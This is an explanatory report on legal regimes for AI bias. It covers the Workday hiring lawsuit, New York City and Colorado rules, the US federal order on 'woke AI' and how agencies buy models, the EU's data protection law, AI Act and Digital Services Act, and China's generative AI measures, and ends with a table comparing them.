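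The plaintiffs also argue that Mobley's degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, could have revealed his race. Karvonen and Marks showed that attending such a college can affect how language models treat applicants, though the model in their test favoured these graduates. Only tests of Workday's own tools could establish whether they are biased, and in which direction. In June 2026 the court ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data because attorney–client privilege protected the data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

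In March 2026 Judge Lin held that job applicants can bring unequal-effect claims under the federal age discrimination law, although two federal appeals courts had ruled otherwise, as HR Dive (2026) reports. She later refused to let Workday appeal early. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and in September the plaintiffs also asked to represent nationwide classes for claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination.

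On 10 November Workday asked Lin to refuse that request and break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions, that nothing shows its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it. Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison can't show whether rejection was more common where the feature was on, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will report them from both kinds of employer. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

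### Audits in New York City and notices in Colorado

New York City tries to expose bias before anyone sues. Since July 2023 its Local Law 144 has required employers that rely on automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

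The law sets no pass mark and does not cover age, disability or politics. If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can understate the gap at a stricter cut-off. In the earlier example, the average scores of two groups differ by 0.1 standard deviations. If the groups are the same size, about 52% of one and 48% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.92. At a cut-off that only 5% of the lower-scoring group pass, the ratio is 0.82.

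Employers can also ignore the law at little risk. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports a maximum penalty of $1,500 per violation per day and cites a December 2025 audit in which the state comptroller criticized enforcement. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

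Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required companies to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI systems, but it never took effect. xAI sued to block it in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the state's attorney general promised not to enforce it while legislators wrote a replacement. The Trump administration had attacked the law in a December 2025 order, saying it might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects. Avoiding unequal effects could make a model's answers false if it meant hiding a real difference between groups, but not if it meant giving identical CVs the same score.

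The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. It drops the duty of reasonable care and does not require anyone to test for bias. Instead, a company must tell people that it uses an automated tool for these decisions. If the outcome is bad for them, the company must explain the tool's role within 30 days, let them correct wrong data and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to overrule the tool and must not simply default to its output. That condition matters because Wilson and colleagues found that people often follow a biased tool's recommendations. But people can ask for review only after a bad outcome, and someone turned down for a job may never suspect that the tool slightly favoured another candidate.

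The bill also clarifies that using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim, and it requires courts to divide the blame between the developer and the company that used the tool. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) quotes a promise by the attorney general's office to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber wants a binding grace period instead. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that California's own rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day but mostly cover tools that operate without real human involvement.

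### "Woke AI" and federal purchasing

The US government has set a standard of political neutrality, but only for models it buys. In July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as one of the most destructive ideologies in AI. The order says this includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often people of each race or sex appear in outputs, and building in concepts such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. One of its examples is an unnamed model that changed the race of historical figures, as Google's Gemini had done.

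The order sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

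The word "intentionally" narrows the rule, so a left lean that a model picked up from pretraining text would not obviously break it. Neither would a right-wing system prompt that the developer had published. The broader demand for neutrality might still prohibit both. The principles are worded to apply to either side, but the only ideology the order names is associated with the left.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) is the budget office's guidance on how agencies should apply the order. Every new contract for a language model must include the two principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, technical documentation, user guides and a way to report biased outputs. For sensitive uses, they can also ask about system prompts, content filters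 and changes made to satisfy foreign governments. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The Department of Energy (2026) added these requirements to its purchasing guidance in May. The budget office's guidance exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

Agencies can also request the results of a vendor's bias tests, such as those using paired political prompts. Developers' own neutrality evaluations fit this description, but the guidance does not specify a test or a minimum score. Since a model can do well on one such test and badly on another, a vendor has some freedom to choose results that make its model look good.

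### Can a government demand neutrality?

The main objection is that officials would decide which political views count as neutral. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argues that the order will promote censorship and make AI less reliable. A company that fears losing contracts might, for example, remove accurate statements about racism because an official could call them ideological. A later administration could use the same power against conservative answers.

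In a 2024 case about state laws on social media moderation, the US Supreme Court held that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". Courts have not settled how far a model's answers count as its developer's speech, but a law requiring every public chatbot to be neutral would face a serious legal challenge.

The administration replies that it is only choosing what to buy. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the order as acknowledging that the government should hesitate to regulate private models, but has an obligation not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. This reply is strong for a model that summarises documents inside an agency, because an agency may choose what its own software writes, much as it may choose the wording of its leaflets.

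The reply is weaker if the condition changes what everyone else gets. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy against prostitution, because it controlled their speech outside the funded programme. Whether AI contracts have a similar reach depends partly on how developers implement the condition. A developer could give agencies a special system prompt, which the guidance allows, and leave its public chatbot unchanged. But if it retrained its main model to keep federal customers, the public would also get the government's version of neutrality.

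### Data, faces and platforms in the European Union

The EU restricts what companies can do with people's political opinions, though it does not require chatbots to be politically neutral. Its General Data Protection Regulation bans processing data that reveal those opinions unless an exception applies, such as when the person has explicitly consented or has clearly made the data public. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection also covers sensitive facts that someone could infer from other data. A company that used GPT-4o to guess people's politics from their posts about religion or science, as Lee and colleagues did, would therefore need an exception. The exception for public data might cover a public post endorsing a party, but probably not a guess based on posts about health.

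The AI Act adds a ban on systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to infer a person's political opinions, race, religion or sexual orientation. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A company that sold a program like Kosinski's for use on individuals would violate it. The ban does not cover inferences from text, although text reveals politics at least as well. The Act also exempts systems built solely for research.

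The Act sets data standards for "high-risk" systems, which include tools that filter job applications. Developers must use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. In strictly limited circumstances, they may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. These duties work best against bias from unrepresentative samples and prejudiced labels. They help less when the data accurately record an unequal society, as in Peters's scholarship example, because better data would reproduce the same gap.

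Employers do not yet have to use tools that meet these standards. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and government screening of visa applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. EU equality law already bans different treatment and unjustified unequal effects in hiring, whether or not an employer uses AI.

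The EU's Digital Services Act governs how online platforms moderate content. Platforms must explain their rules, including their use of algorithms, and apply them in a "diligent, objective and proportionate" way. When a platform removes a post, it must generally give the user reasons and disclose whether it used automation. Most platforms must also offer appeals that are not decided by software alone, and publish estimates of their automated systems' error rates. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to free expression, equal treatment and elections.

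These duties could help people when a filter mistakes their dialect or reclaimed slurs for abuse. But the Act does not require equal error rates across demographic or political groups, and a large gap between groups may not show in a platform's overall error rate. The Act gives outside researchers some rights to the data they need to find such gaps. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

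### Required conformity in China

China requires models to conform to an official political position. Article 4 of its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires providers that serve the public to "uphold the core socialist values". It forbids content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, sex, age and other traits.

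A 2024 Chinese government technical standard requires models to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The permitted set includes questions about China's political system and history, so to comply, a model has to give acceptable answers on these subjects rather than avoid them entirely.

These rules probably influence how Chinese models answer political questions, but they can't explain every answer that looks pro-Chinese. In Lim and Röttger's test, American models also became more favourable on Chinese issues when they wrote in Chinese.

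### What each regime would catch

The table compares the main legal tools for each kind of bias. The last column covers only China's generative AI measures.

| Kind of bias | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scores because of race or sex | Civil rights law, usually if applicants prove intent | Equality law; AI Act duties from December 2027 | General duty to prevent discrimination |
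| Unequal effect of a neutral hiring rule | Private lawsuits; New York City audits | Equality law | No specific test |
| Stereotypes in stories or pictures | Federal purchasing rules, in some cases | Little, unless they affect a decision | Duty to prevent discrimination |
| Political slant in a chatbot's answers | Federal purchasing rules only | No neutrality rule | Only departures from the official position |
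| Conspiracy theories | Federal purchasing rules, as a failure of truth-seeking | Risk duties for the largest platforms | Ban on false and harmful information |
| Unequal moderation | No general rule | Digital Services Act | No rule on equal treatment of political camps |
| Inferring a person's politics | No general federal ban | Data protection law; ban on inference from biometric data | No specific rule |

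The widest gap in US and EU law concerns political slant. Neither has a general rule against a public chatbot writing a careful essay for one party and a weak one for its rival. Chinese law would prohibit an essay only if it crossed the government's political limits, so a completely one-sided model could still comply.

Regulation also mostly doesn't cover stereotypes until they affect a decision. If a model makes every nurse in its stories a woman, nobody has lost a job or a loan, so discrimination law has little to apply to. The US purchasing order lists manipulating representation as a form of bias, so it could even discourage a developer from varying the nurses' sex. However, a story about an unspecified nurse contains no historical fact to distort.
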